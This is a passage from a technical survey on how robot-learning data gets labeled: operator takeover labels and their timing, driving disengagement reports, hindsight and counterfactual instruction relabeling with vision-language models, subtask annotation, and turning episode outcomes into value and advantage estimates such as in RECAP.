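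The robot's actions at the moment of a takeover were about as good, relative to the best available action, as its actions at other times, but progress had stalled or reversed in the steps leading up to the takeover. A takeover therefore suggests that those steps went badly as a whole, while the last action before it may be no worse than usual. The setup may partly explain this result, because participants were supposed to step in when the robot was unsuccessful or made too little progress.

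Even so, stalled progress predicted takeovers rather poorly. In held-out data, a rule based on it caught 61% of the intervention moments, but only 17.5% of the moments it flagged were interventions. A rule based on the quality of the current action did worse, catching 45% of the intervention moments, and only 11% of the moments it flagged were interventions.

People also intervene late. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026), people supervised a simulated car. Sometimes the supervisor didn't react in time, and sometimes they noticed a mistake but waited to see whether the car would recover. A late correction shows the policy how to get out of serious trouble but not how to avoid the small error that caused it.

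To measure the effect, Zhu and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid with HG-DAgger, using an expert policy as the supervisor and the same amount of expert data each time. The average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with average delays and 3,343 with long ones. The reward was about 20% lower with long delays than with short ones, even though HG-DAgger doesn't label the actions before a takeover.

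### Which actions get the wrong label

When an operator takes over from a robot, the labeling software marks a fixed number of the robot's most recent actions as bad and everything earlier as good. If the robot performs 10 actions a second and the operator takes over 1.5 seconds after it starts to go wrong, the trouble began 15 actions before the takeover.

If the robot spent the whole 1.5 seconds pushing a cup toward the edge of the table, all 15 actions are bad. A 10-step window correctly marks the last 10 as bad but labels the first five as good, including the one that started the problem. A 30-step window marks all 15 as bad, but it also marks the 15 actions before them, when the robot was still doing fine.

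The labels are worse if there was only one bad action. Say the robot closed its gripper too early at action 15, missed the cup, and then moved toward the shelf with nothing in its hand. If those movements were fine in themselves, a 10-step window marks 10 good actions as bad and misses the only mistake.

| What went wrong | Window | Bad actions labeled good | Good actions labeled bad | Total wrong |
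|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing the cup for 15 actions | 10 steps | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Pushing the cup for 15 actions | 30 steps | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| One early grasp at action 15 | 10 steps | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| One early grasp at action 15 | 30 steps | 0 | 29 | 29 |

A team could mark the last 10 actions as bad and leave the 20 before them out of training. That removes all the wrong labels in the cup-pushing case but leaves 10 wrong labels in the early-grasp case. The errors are systematic, because if an operator is always 1.5 seconds late, the same part of the mistake is mislabeled every time. With a short window, the policy may keep learning that the first step toward a failure is fine.

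Zhu and colleagues had similar trouble with Expert Intervention Learning, an older method that penalizes states shortly before a takeover. Marking all 30 steps before a takeover as bad worked poorly, and so did treating every unmarked state as good. They settled on treating only states outside the 30-step window as good. Even then, every highway run ended early, for example because the car crashed or left the road. But on a roundabout, the method completed the task about as often as HG-DAgger did.

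Their own method asks the supervisor to rate how late each takeover was:

1. The car has made a minor mistake.
2. It has made a significant one, such as an error that will cause a crash within 10 steps.
3. It needs an immediate takeover.
4. It has already crashed, or the takeover can't prevent the run from ending.

The rating represents how much error the supervisor tolerated before stepping in. The software then compares stretches of driving from different runs. Suppose one stretch ended in a takeover and another did not. If the supervisor tolerated at least as much error in the first, the first must contain more error. From many such comparisons, a model learns a separate penalty for each action, so actions in the same window can be blamed to different degrees. The policy learns to avoid actions with high penalties while imitating the supervisor's corrections.

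On the highway, this cut the share of runs that ended early from 85% with HG-DAgger to 34%. The share rose to 58% when Zhu and colleagues replaced the supervisor's ratings with the lateness they had planned for each run. The benefit was smaller at an intersection, where early endings fell from 45% to 40% and completion rates were about the same. All of these tests were in simulation. A robot arm may need a different scale, since a dropped cup and a stalled grasp aren't equally urgent.

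### Were the person's actions good?

HG-DAgger assumes that human corrections are good, and Amin and colleagues mark every correction as good. But in the *Q-OIL* study, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant, according to the value estimates. In 30.1% of the stretches under human control, the robot ended up farther from the goal than it started. An average action during a takeover implied 3.16 times as many remaining steps as the best action, compared with 1.91 times for ordinary demonstrations.

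Differences in technique probably explain some of this. The final policies often preferred different actions from the person's, and Teegavarapu and colleagues think this is partly because a task can have several solutions, such as grasping from the left or the right. A value estimate learned from one solution may underrate another. The participants also used a simplified controller and had to start from whatever position the robot had reached. The exact percentages may not carry over to a real fleet, but they make it hard to justify labeling every correction as good.

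A policy can still learn from imperfect corrections if the training doesn't treat them as correct. Four people supervised six methods on two simulated tasks, and *Q-OIL* did best. HG-DAgger learned something, while HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 to 12,000 steps available. This doesn't contradict HIL-SERL's good results with more time, because the training runs were short.

A real two-armed robot trained with *Q-OIL* put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 15 of 30 attempts. When trained the same way without the bonus, the robot learned to pick up the bottle but never completed the task.

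### Was everything else acceptable?

A person may leave a robot alone because it is doing well, because they are waiting to see what happens, or because they are looking somewhere else. The labeling software can't distinguish these cases. Zhu and colleagues expect supervisors to trust a policy more as it improves, which would delay takeovers further. A falling takeover rate could then be partly due to less attentive supervision.

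The problem grows when one person watches many robots. If an operator watches four robots in turn for five seconds each, every robot goes unwatched for 15 seconds at a time. At 10 actions a second, each robot takes 150 actions in that time without a takeover, whatever it does.

Self-driving tests have stricter supervision. California's Department of Motor Vehicles defines a test driver as someone in the driver's seat who monitors the road and the vehicle and can take over immediately. Even a full-time observer can miss a failure that isn't visible, such as a peg that stops just short of the end of its socket. RLIF doesn't penalize the policy for unnoticed failures, so training could favor failures that people tend to miss.

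Operators also differ in how much they tolerate before intervening. If the most cautious operator always works at the grocery station, the policy gets more negative labels there than for equally good behavior elsewhere. A high rate of negative labels in the training data could then reflect a harder task or a more cautious operator.

### When nothing was wrong: driving disengagements

An operator may take over as a precaution when someone walks near the robot, or because moving the arm by hand is quicker. Driving tests are a large real-world example of what happens when such takeovers are confused with failures.

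California has required companies that test self-driving cars to report takeovers, called disengagements, since 2014. Section 227.50 of the California Code of Regulations, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, defined a disengagement as switching off the autonomous mode when a failure of the technology had been detected, or when safety required a person to take control or switch the system off. For each disengagement, the company's annual report had to give the type of road, a plain-language description of the cause, and who or what initiated it. Companies also reported how many miles each car drove in autonomous mode each month.

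The most recent reports cover more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). The department warns that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies". It doesn't explain why, but under the rule companies had to judge whether each takeover was necessary for safety, and a cautious test driver and a relaxed one could produce very different counts with the same software.

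Official descriptions of the rule differ on what it covered. The regulation's definition excluded routine takeovers that involved neither a failure nor a safety need. But the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the new rules, describes the old requirement as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones.

Companies also tested on different roads and in different conditions. The reports left out testing on private roads or in other states, as well as cars operating under a deployment permit. A company that moved its best cars from testing to deployment would therefore have removed their miles from its reports, and its disengagement rate could have risen without any change in the software.

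California adopted new autonomous vehicle rules on April 28, 2026, though some provisions take effect later (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The rules drop disengagement reports, which the DMV concluded "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must now report takeovers in which a test driver responds to a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. They no longer have to report precautionary takeovers that involve no such failure.

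The new rules also require companies to report events that don't depend on a test driver's decision to take over, such as hard braking and driverless cars getting stuck. In the version the California DMV described in February, a braking event counts if the car slows by at least 3 meters per second while decelerating at more than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second. The braking requirement applies to test drives on roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more.

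A robot fleet can use the same approach by recording drops, collisions and long stalls separately from takeovers. But the narrower definition may exclude takeovers in which a car made a poor decision while all its systems worked normally, and those are some of the most useful takeovers to label for training a policy.

### Practical checks

The easiest improvement is to log why each takeover happened. After the episode, the operator can record the reason as a failure, a precaution, convenience or an equipment problem, and rate how late the takeover was. Zhu and colleagues note that this rating can wait until after data collection, so it doesn't have to distract anyone from the robots. The team can then give negative labels only to takeovers marked as failures and leave out the precautionary ones until it has checked them.

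To check whether takeovers were necessary, the team can replay a sample of them in simulation without the intervention. It recreates the scene a second or two before the takeover, lets the policy continue, and records whether it fails. Several runs per takeover are better than one, because small differences can change the outcome. If the policy fails in 120 of 200 replays, each of a different takeover, about 60% of takeovers were necessary, give or take seven percentage points. The estimate's accuracy depends on the simulator, which may model contact, soft objects and the actions of people nearby poorly. Where nothing can break, operators can instead signal that they would have taken over and let the real robot continue.

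Simulated operators are less reliable for choosing a training method. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that the ranking of methods changed with the rule that decided when the simulated person took over. HG-DAgger did well when a single bad action triggered a takeover, while HIL-SERL benefited from random takeovers. A rule that triggered takeovers when progress stalled reproduced the ranking from real supervisors, but that comparison involved only six methods and four people.

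A team should also measure whether operators agree. It can show two operators the same clips and ask whether and when they would take over. Some clips should end just before a real takeover. Others should come from uninterrupted episodes and be cut to similar lengths, so that operators can't tell the two kinds apart by where they end.

Raw agreement can be misleading when takeovers are rare. Suppose each operator would take over in 10 of 100 clips, and they give the same answer on 90. That sounds good, but they would agree on 82 by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for this, is

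κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which gives (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The two operators picked the same clip only five times out of ten. With agreement that low, the team should settle on a shared rule for when to take over before it trains on the labels. The differences in timing are useful too, because they show how wide the unlabeled gap before a takeover needs to be.

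## Writing instructions and annotations onto recordings afterwards

Hindsight relabeling gives an episode a new goal or instruction that matches what the robot did. If a robot told to fetch a red cup brings a blue one, the attempt has failed, but the recording is still a good example of fetching the blue cup. Relabeling can turn such failures into usable training data and supply instructions for recordings that never had any, but the new labels may also be wrong.

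### Goals that sensors can measure

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) explains the idea with an example from hockey. A player shoots and the puck passes to the right of the net. The shot would have scored if the net had been further right, so the player can still learn from it.

In their main experiments, a simulated robot arm moved a box or a puck to a target position. Training went like this:

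1. The robot attempts a goal g. It gets a reward of 0 at each step where the object is within a small distance of g, and −1 otherwise.
2. The software stores every step with g and its reward.
3. The software takes the object's final position as a new goal g′, recalculates the rewards for g′, and stores every step again.
4. The policy and its value estimates train on both copies.

They also tried the method on a toy problem with a row of switches, where each action flips one switch and the goal is to reach a particular pattern. Ordinary reinforcement learning solved it only with up to 13 switches, because with more it almost never reached the goal by chance. With relabeling, it solved it with up to 50.

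The second copy is exactly right if three conditions hold. First, the software must be able to measure the goal the robot reached, so that the new label is true by construction. Second, the goal must not affect the physics. A box slides the same way whatever the robot was trying to do, so a learning method that accepts actions chosen for another purpose can reuse the recording. Third, the same action in the same state must always have the same result, because otherwise the recording may show a lucky outcome.

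### When the outcome was partly luck

*USHER* (Schramm, Granados and colleagues, 2022) shows what happens when the last condition fails. In its example, a robot can take a long, safe path or a short path across a risky square that stops it 75% of the time. Suppose it tries the short path 100 times and gets across 25 times. Relabeling sets each attempt's goal to the place where the attempt ended, so only those 25 attempts are labeled "reach the far side", and the risky path appears to work every time in the relabeled data.

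Keeping the original goals helps, but Schramm and colleagues note that relabeling methods usually keep them for only one in five or one in nine training samples. Giving the lucky attempts less weight isn't enough either, because the stuck attempts never appear with this goal at all. Schramm and colleagues therefore choose some of the new goals at random, whatever happened in the attempt, and weight each step by

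W = P(g | s, a) / (α P(g | s, a) + (1 − α) P(g | s′)).

P(g | s, a) is the probability that relabeling will pick goal g after action a in state s, and P(g | s′) is the same probability once the next state s′ is known. α sets the share of random goals. The full formula also includes the policy's original goal and the time remaining.

For the risky square, P(g | s, a) is 0.25, and P(g | s′) is 1 if the robot got across and 0 if it got stuck. With α = 0.5, half of the examples show the true mix of outcomes and half show only crossings, so 62.5% of all examples are crossings. The formula gives crossings a weight of 0.4 and stuck attempts a weight of 2, which restores the true shares of 25% and 75%. Schramm and colleagues limit the weights to keep training stable, and got the best performance with a range of about 0.77 to 1.3. In this example, those limits would remove only part of the bias.

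This kind of luck is common with real robots, for example when a gripper barely catches the rim of a mug. Policies trained to imitate whatever preceded a high reward can learn, in the same way, to repeat actions that earned the reward only by luck.

### Goals written as sentences

A sensor cannot put the final state into words, so a model has to describe what happened. Its description could be wrong, making the new label false even if the outcome did not depend on luck.

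*Robotic Skill Acquisition via Instruction Augmentation with Vision-Language Models* (Xiao, Chan and colleagues, 2022) describes DIAL, an early system for adding instructions to existing recordings. Operators had recorded 80,000 demonstrations of kitchen tasks by following 551 standard commands. People looked at the first and last frames of 2,800 demonstrations and wrote two descriptions of each demonstration. The team used these descriptions to fine-tune CLIP, a model that scores how well an image and a text match. The fine-tuned model then scored 18,719 candidate instructions, from people and from the language model GPT-3, against the first and last frames of every demonstration.

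The team kept either the k best matches for each demonstration or only those with a probability of at least p. People checked a sample of 50 demonstrations for accuracy. Each trained policy then attempted 80 trials across 60 new instructions.

| Rule for keeping labels | Labels added | Accuracy | Success on new instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | – | 42.5% |
| Best 1 | 80,000 | 68.0% | 50.0% |
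| Best 3 | 240,000 | 65.3% | 48.8% |
| Best 10 | 800,000 | 57.0% | 35.0% |
| p at least 0.1 | 128,422 | 61.9% | 40.0% |
| p at least 0.2 | 38,516 | 68.8% | 60.0% |
| p at least 0.3 | 17,013 | 76.0% | 56.3% |

Nearly a third of the added labels used to train the best policy were wrong. But adding more labels didn't make up for lower accuracy. At the measured accuracy, the "best 10" rule added about 456,000 correct labels and the strictest rule about 13,000, yet the policy trained with the strictest rule did much better. With 80 trials per policy, each success rate could be off by about 11 percentage points, so the table doesn't show whether 0.2 is a better threshold than 0.3.

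Rewriting instructions without looking at the images reduced success to 27.5% with synonym swaps and to 30.0% with replacements proposed by GPT-3. DIAL used only the first and last frames, so it couldn't describe how the robot had done the task.

Blank and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Robot Policy Learning via Zero-Shot Labeling with Foundation Models*, used the whole video. Their system, NILS, labeled more than 115,000 episodes from 430 hours of recordings in three stages:

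1. Several vision models list the objects in the scene, using many frames in case something hides an object in one of them.
2. Other models track each object's position, its state (such as an open drawer) and its distance from the gripper.
3. The software looks for moments when several of these signals change together, cuts the video there, and has a language model turn the changes into an instruction.

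People judged the labels that NILS and GPT-4o gave to 14 long recordings, each containing at least 20 tasks. NILS was right 66% of the time when it found the task boundaries itself and 84% when it was given the correct ones, so a large part of its error came from cutting the video in the wrong place. GPT-4o was right only 51% of the time even with the correct boundaries. It often named the right object but got the order of events wrong.

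NILS labeled 31,000 episodes for about $200, compared with an estimated $5,000 for crowdsourced labels. On a real robot, a policy trained on its labels succeeded in 19 of 30 trials, and one trained on human labels succeeded in 18 of 30. That is too few trials to show that the two policies are equally good. The human labels also contained errors, including a link to a YouTube video.

### Adding instructions the robot did not follow

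Even correct labels may not teach a policy to follow instructions. If almost every recording that shows a chest of drawers has the label "open the drawer", the policy can infer the task from the image alone. *CAST* (Glossop, Chen et al., 2025) describes this using the conditional mutual information I(a; ℓ | o), which measures how much the instruction ℓ reveals about the action a once the observation o is known. When this is close to zero, using the instruction barely improves the policy's predictions of the action.

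Their solution is counterfactual relabeling, which adds instructions that the robot could have followed but didn't. For a wheeled robot, it works as follows:

1. Software cuts each recording into simple movements, such as "turn left" or "go forward", based on changes in the robot's heading.
2. A VLM, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, describes the scene and writes instructions that fit the whole recording. It then checks them against the list of movements and removes any that conflict, such as "move down the hallway on the right" when the robot turned left.
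3. At each cut, the VLM suggests something else the robot could have done, along with the simple movement that would begin it.
4. A small policy that follows only simple commands generates the actions for that movement.

The method pairs the same image with several instructions and different actions, so the policy has to use the instruction to predict the action. For example, it might add "put the corn on the plate" to a recording of a robot arm putting corn in a pot.

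Eleven people evaluated 440 of the navigation labels. They judged about 60% of the hindsight labels and 70% of the counterfactual labels to be correct. The VLM recognized landmarks well but often misdescribed how the robot moved relative to them. One label described the robot as moving along a path toward a building when it had left the path. Many of the incorrect counterfactual labels were paired with movements that would probably have caused a collision.

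Even so, adding the counterfactual examples roughly doubled the success rate in both navigation and manipulation. Some mistakes seem tolerable if the labels make the instruction matter more, though the study didn't compare accurate and inaccurate counterfactual labels. The robot never carried out the alternative endings, so there are no images of what would have happened. Its success rate fell from 63% to about 40% when a person walked in front of it, and Glossop and colleagues think the missing images may be part of the reason.

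### Labeling the steps within an episode

Many recent VLAs also train on subtask labels, and software now writes these on a large scale. *PDRVLA* (2026) covers about 1.88 million episodes and 20,101 hours. It reuses existing subtask labels where it can and has a VLM, Qwen3.8-27B, label the rest. The VLM processes only a sparse sample of frames, and software copies its labels to the frames in between, so the subtask boundaries are unlikely to be more precise than the gaps between sampled frames.

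People still label some of the largest datasets. In *FineART* (Choghari, Kooijmans and colleagues, 2026), one team recorded 40,543 episodes, a second wrote 533,913 subtask labels without help from a VLM, and a third checked a sample. *FineVLA* (2026) combines human and VLM labeling. People verified detailed instructions for 47,159 episodes, chosen from 972,247, and the team then trained a VLM to label more in the same style.

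It isn't always obvious where a subtask ends. The median subtask lasts 8.6 seconds in *FineART* but 3.5 seconds in ABC-130K, another large dataset of two-armed robots. Choghari and colleagues found that ABC-130K often labels single actions such as "grab", while their own labels more often cover several movements. A policy trained on both could learn two different standards for when a step is finished. *From Foundation to Application* (2026) avoids this by giving its VLM a fixed rule. Grasping, carrying and releasing an object count as one subtask, and a new one begins only when the object or type of action changes, or when a long pause marks a new goal.

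The robot's own measurements can help place the boundaries between subtasks. *Differentiate-and-Inject* (2026) splits recordings where the gripper grasps or releases something, has a VLM label each segment several times, and takes the most common answer. *InSight* (2026) gives its VLM a description of the arm's measured motion with each frame, so that the model can compare it with the image. Gripper measurements won't help with a subtask that involves no grasp, such as wiping a table. Majority votes remove random mistakes but not ones the model makes every time.

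### What a policy learns from a wrong label

The same kinds of mistake come up in many of these systems, but they teach the policy different things.

| Error | What the robot did | Label | What the policy may learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | Picked up the blue cup | "Pick up the red cup" | Color words don't matter |
| Wrong relation | Put the spoon left of the plate | "Put the spoon right of the plate" | "Left" and "right" don't matter, or mean the opposite |
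| Accident described as the intention | Reached for the cereal and knocked over a can | "Knock over the can" | An unreliable way to do the task |
| Too vague | Put the corn in the pot, next to an empty plate | "Move the corn" | Do whatever is most common in this scene |
| Boundary in the wrong place | Closed its gripper on the cup after the next subtask had begun | "Pick up the cup" ends before the grasp | Stop before grasping |

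Labels that read well but name the wrong object can teach a policy to ignore a word. Suppose 100 recordings show a red cup and a blue cup on a table, and the robot picks up each cup in 50 of them. If the labeler writes "pick up the red cup" for all 100, the policy can predict the recorded actions just as well without the word "red".

Suppose the labeler instead gets the color wrong 30% of the time. Of the 50 recordings labeled "red", 35 show the red cup and 15 the blue one. A policy that copies these proportions would take the wrong cup in 30% of attempts. With an error rate of e, the color word carries

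1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

bits of information about the choice. Perfect labels carry one bit, labels with 10% errors carry 0.53, and labels with 30% errors carry only 0.12. A policy could still learn to prefer the correct cup from such a weak signal, but the signal can easily get lost if most scenes contain only one cup and the color rarely matters.

A nonsense label such as the YouTube link is much easier to find than a fluent wrong one, and nobody will give it to the robot as a command. A fluent wrong label contains words that people will later use in commands, and it can look normal to anyone who reads it without watching the video. For example, the VLM labeler's prompt in *Task Robustness via Re-Labelling Vision-Action Robot Data* (2026) includes an example where the task is to put a white mug on the left plate, but the listed steps put it on the right plate.

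An accident is harder to classify because the label may be true. The robot did knock over the can, but the arm hit it by chance, and the same movement might miss next time. This is the same problem as the risky square, and it also teaches the policy to treat a collision as good behavior.

A label can be accurate but too vague to identify which object the robot used. When a scene contained two objects of the same class, *FineART*'s labels specified which one the robot used 81.4% of the time, compared with 44.0% in ABC-130K. A policy trained with *FineART*'s subtask labels scored 100% on a test of spatial instructions, while a matched policy trained without subtask labels scored 32%. Because the second policy had no subtask labels at all, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of more specific labels. The benefit of subtask labels was much smaller in a comparison across six tasks, where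 average success was 28% with them and 26% without.

Boundary errors can do more damage than their length suggests, because many policies predict a sequence of actions at once. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) trains on sequences of 50 actions, or 2.5 seconds at 20 actions per second. It cuts each sequence at the subtask boundary and fills the rest by repeating the last action, which keeps the next subtask's actions out of the example. But if the boundary comes half a second before the gripper closes, the example for "pick up the cup" ends with the gripper open, and the policy learns to hold it open.

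### Labels for objects on the road

Recordings from self-driving cars need a different kind of annotation, usually a three-dimensional box around every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian. Unlike the software driving the car, software that labels recordings offline can use later frames as well as earlier ones. If a van hides a cyclist for a second, the labeling software can fill in the cyclist's path from the frames before and after. It can still miss an object that is visible only briefly, or give it the wrong size in every frame.

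Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, searched two driving datasets for objects that human labelers at commercial vendors had missed. Their tool, Fixy, learns the usual sizes and speeds of objects from existing labels. It then runs a detection model on the recordings and looks for objects that the model tracks consistently over time but that people never labeled. It puts those with the most plausible sizes and speeds at the top of a list for a person to check.

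The public dataset, from the ride-hailing company Lyft, had errors in 32 of its 46 validation scenes. About 69% of Fixy's top ten suggestions were real errors, compared with 32% to 39% for a simpler hand-written rule. The team also checked everything in one 15-second scene from its own dataset by hand, and Fixy found 18 of the 24 missing objects. One error it found in the team's data was a motorcycle close to the car, visible for less than a second, which an internal audit had also missed.

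People made these errors, so the study doesn't measure how often automatic labelers miss objects, though it does show that human labels are an imperfect standard for judging those labelers. Fixy also depends on the detection model detecting what people missed, so it would be less useful for checking labels from a similar model. Operators of a robot fleet could rank subtask labels in the same way, for example by flagging a grasp that supposedly lasted 40 seconds.

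### Checking the new labels

A second model can check whether a label rules out the other tasks that were possible in the scene. The software lists several possible tasks, such as picking up the red cup, picking up the blue cup and moving the plate. It shows the second model the video without the label and asks which task the robot performed. If the answer doesn't match the label, the label is probably wrong. The software can then show the model the label and the first frame and ask which of the tasks fit the label. If more than one does, the label is too vague.

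Suppose the labeler is right on 700 of 1,000 episodes with two cups, and the second model is right on 800. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 620 episodes, and 560 of those labels (90%) are correct. The improvement disappears if both models make the same mistakes.

The team can also withhold labels below a confidence threshold, as Xiao and colleagues did. With their threshold of 0.2, more than half of the demonstrations received no new label. These demonstrations can still be useful if their original commands were accurate. As with success detectors, the team needs a hand-checked sample to set the threshold, and if resources allow, it should also train policies with two or three thresholds. It should check accuracy separately for colors, positions and object names, since a labeler with good average accuracy may still confuse left and right.

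The most direct check is to retrain the policy, then change only the instruction in a scene where several tasks are possible. Xiao and colleagues put three cans on a table and asked for the left, middle or right one. The policy trained with DIAL's labels picked the correct can each time, while the other policies repeated the same motion or chose a can at random. The scene has to offer a real choice for the test to show a difference. In the manipulation tests by Glossop and colleagues, the policies with and without counterfactual training performed about equally well until the team added distractor objects.

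A team can run this test with ten trials per instruction and record which can the robot picks. If the robot picks the middle can in eight of ten trials whatever the instruction, it will succeed in about 10 of the 30 trials without having learned what "left" or "right" means. The overall success rate could hide this, but a table of requested against chosen cans makes it obvious. The team can then check the labels that use those words against the recordings.

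## Turning outcomes into values and advantages

An outcome label covers a whole episode, but the policy has to learn which of the episode's actions to repeat. In Amin and colleagues' T-shirt task, the robot has 200 seconds and takes 50 actions a second, so one label can cover 10,000 actions. Filtered imitation copies the crumpling if the robot crumples the shirt, smooths it out and finishes the fold. It also discards three minutes of good folding if the robot then drops the shirt.

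A value function reduces this problem by comparing similar moments from many episodes. If episodes in which the shirt gets crumpled usually end late or fail, the value function predicts a low value for a crumpled shirt. The action that crumpled it then gets a negative advantage, even in an episode that succeeded. Labeling errors spread in the same way. If a detector keeps labeling one kind of failure as a success, the value function learns to predict success from the moments that lead to that failure.

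### How RECAP grades an action

Amin and colleagues' method, RECAP ("RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies"), turns each episode's outcome label into rewards. Every step before the last gets a reward of −1. The last step gets 0 if the episode succeeded and −C if it failed, where C is a constant large enough to give failed episodes low totals.

The return at time t is the sum of the rewards from t to the end. In a successful episode, this is minus the number of steps remaining, and in a failed one it is lower by C. The software then scales the returns to between −1 and 0 using each task's maximum episode length, so that short and long tasks can share one model.

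The value function is a VLM with 670 million parameters. It takes the camera images and the instruction and predicts a probability for each of 201 ranges of return. Training raises the probability of the range that contains the episode's actual return. The value V is the average of the ranges, weighted by their probabilities. Amin and colleagues say other estimators could in principle do better, but they found this one simple and highly reliable.

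The advantage of the action at time t compares two predictions that are N steps apart:

A = (r_t + … + r_{t+N−1}) + V(o_{t+N}) − V(o_t)

Here r is the reward and o is what the robot observes. After pre-training, N is 50, or one second of movement. Suppose the model predicts 100 remaining steps now and 40 one second later. Before scaling, the advantage is −50 − 40 + 100 = 10, because the robot is ten steps ahead of the prediction. During pre-training, N extends to the end of the episode, so the actual return replaces the later prediction.

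If the advantage exceeds a threshold for the task, the software adds the text "Advantage: positive" to the policy's input. Otherwise it adds "Advantage: negative". Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the newly collected data counts as positive. For T-shirts and shorts they allowed only about 10%, because training on demonstrations had produced a policy that usually succeeded but was slow. For pre-training, their appendix lists about 30% of the demonstration data as positive, but the main text gives the threshold as the 30th percentile of the predicted values. These are different quantities, so anyone reproducing the method has to choose one.

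Human corrections get the positive tag regardless of their advantage. In the conference version of the paper, Amin and colleagues write that they chose this deliberately, although the learned advantages could also be used to grade corrections.

The policy then trains on all the data, with the tag as part of its input. It learns what good and bad actions look like in the same situation, and the deployed robot always gets the positive tag. The software leaves the tag out of 30% of training examples, so the policy can also act without one. This allows classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the difference between the tagged and untagged behavior. Amin and colleagues use only moderate guidance, because strong guidance can make the robot's motions too aggressive.

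### What RECAP achieved

The main results measure throughput, the number of successful completions per hour, as well as the success rate.

| Task | Baseline | Result with RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| Varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | The same model fine-tuned on demonstrations | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Double espresso | The same model fine-tuned on demonstrations | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
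| T-shirts and shorts | The policy that collected the first round | Throughput up 50% after two rounds |
| Box assembly | The policy that collected the first round | Throughput fell after one round, then improved twofold with the second |

The success rate was above 90% on every task except varied laundry. The T-shirt result is the clearest evidence for learning from outcomes, because its two rounds used no human corrections. Each round of box assembly used 600 episodes without interventions and 360 with them, so the improvement on that task could come from either kind.

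Amin and colleagues also trained policies for T-shirts and shorts on the same data with two other methods. Advantage-weighted regression, which imitates actions with a high advantage more strongly, reached a reasonable success rate but produced a slower policy. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, also fell well short. The advantages were therefore more useful as tags than as weights in this test. But Amin and colleagues write that they did not systematically study how sensitive the results are to the threshold or to how interventions are labeled.

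### Learning values by bootstrapping

In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang and colleagues give a reward of 1 at the end of a successful episode and 0 everywhere else. Their critic, Q(s, a), predicts the discounted future reward if the robot carries out a short sequence of actions a in situation s. A second model, V(s), predicts the distribution of the critic's values over the actions in the stored data for that situation.

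The critic trains toward this target:

Q(s, a) ← r + γᴴ × quantile_τ(V(s′))

H is the number of actions in the sequence, r is the discounted reward during the sequence, γ is the discount factor and s′ is the situation that follows. Training one prediction on another in this way is called bootstrapping. The target is the τ quantile of the predicted distribution, so a higher τ makes it more optimistic, and a τ of 0.5 gives the median. The software lowers τ when the distribution is spread out, and τ averaged 0.52 during training on stored data.

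With bootstrapping, a success label first raises the value of the last sequence, then the one before it, and so on, which is slow for tasks that last thousands of steps. When training on stored data for the four long tasks, Wang and colleagues therefore sum the rewards over ten sequences before bootstrapping. They found such long targets less effective during live training, possibly because the recordings switch between the policy's actions and a person's.

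The policy starts from a fixed reference policy, π_ref, trained on demonstrations. The target for improvement is

π(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) × exp(Q(s, a) / λ),

where a smaller λ lets the critic change the policy more. Training uses the critic's gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the actions would raise Q the fastest. RECAP can only mark recorded actions as good or bad, while the gradient can lead the policy to actions that no robot has tried. That allows faster improvement, but it also means that the policy relies on the critic where there is less data to correct it.

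After four hours of live training, the policy's average score was 0.95, compared with 0.76 for imitation of demonstrations and 0.85 for the team's own version of RECAP. On the four long tasks, it averaged 0.91. These scores give one point for each completed step and half a point for a step with a small flaw or one retry, so 0.91 doesn't mean 91% of the episodes succeeded. In a separate test, replacing the distribution with a single predicted number lowered the long-task average from 0.91 to 0.78. Keeping the distribution of outcomes therefore seems to matter most when episodes are long.

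### One false success in both methods

As an invented example, suppose ten recorded episodes reach a point where a robot holds a peg just above a socket. The robot seats the peg in five episodes, jams it at the mouth of the socket and lets go in three, and drops it in two. Every episode ends six steps later, and C is 20, so a success has a return of −6 and a failure has a return of −26.

With correct labels, the value above the socket is the average of the ten returns, −16. Suppose RECAP calculates advantages over three steps. After those steps, a peg sliding into place has a value of −3, and a jammed or dropped peg has a value of −23. Seating the peg has an advantage of −3 − 3 + 16 = 10, and jamming it has an advantage of −3 − 23 + 16 = −10. The detector may mistake some of the jams for successes.

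| Labels | Value above the socket | Advantage of seating | Advantage of jamming | Advantage of dropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | −16 | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| One jam labeled a success | −14 | 8 | −5.3 | −12 |
| All three jams labeled successes | −10 | 4 | 4 | −16 |
| All three, and jams end two steps sooner | −9.4 | 3.4 | 5.4 | −16.6 |

A single false success has fairly little effect here. The value of a jammed peg is an average over three episodes, so all three jams keep a negative advantage, including the mislabeled one. The pre-training version of the formula is more sensitive to the error because it uses the episode's own return. With that version, the mislabeled jam would get an advantage of −6 + 14 = 8, the same as a properly seated peg.

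If the detector labels every jam a success, the value function cannot learn that a jam is a failure. Every episode that passes through the jammed state is a silent failure with a success label, so the model treats a jammed peg as three steps from success. The error also raises the value of earlier actions that usually lead to a jam, which may include grasping the peg at an angle.

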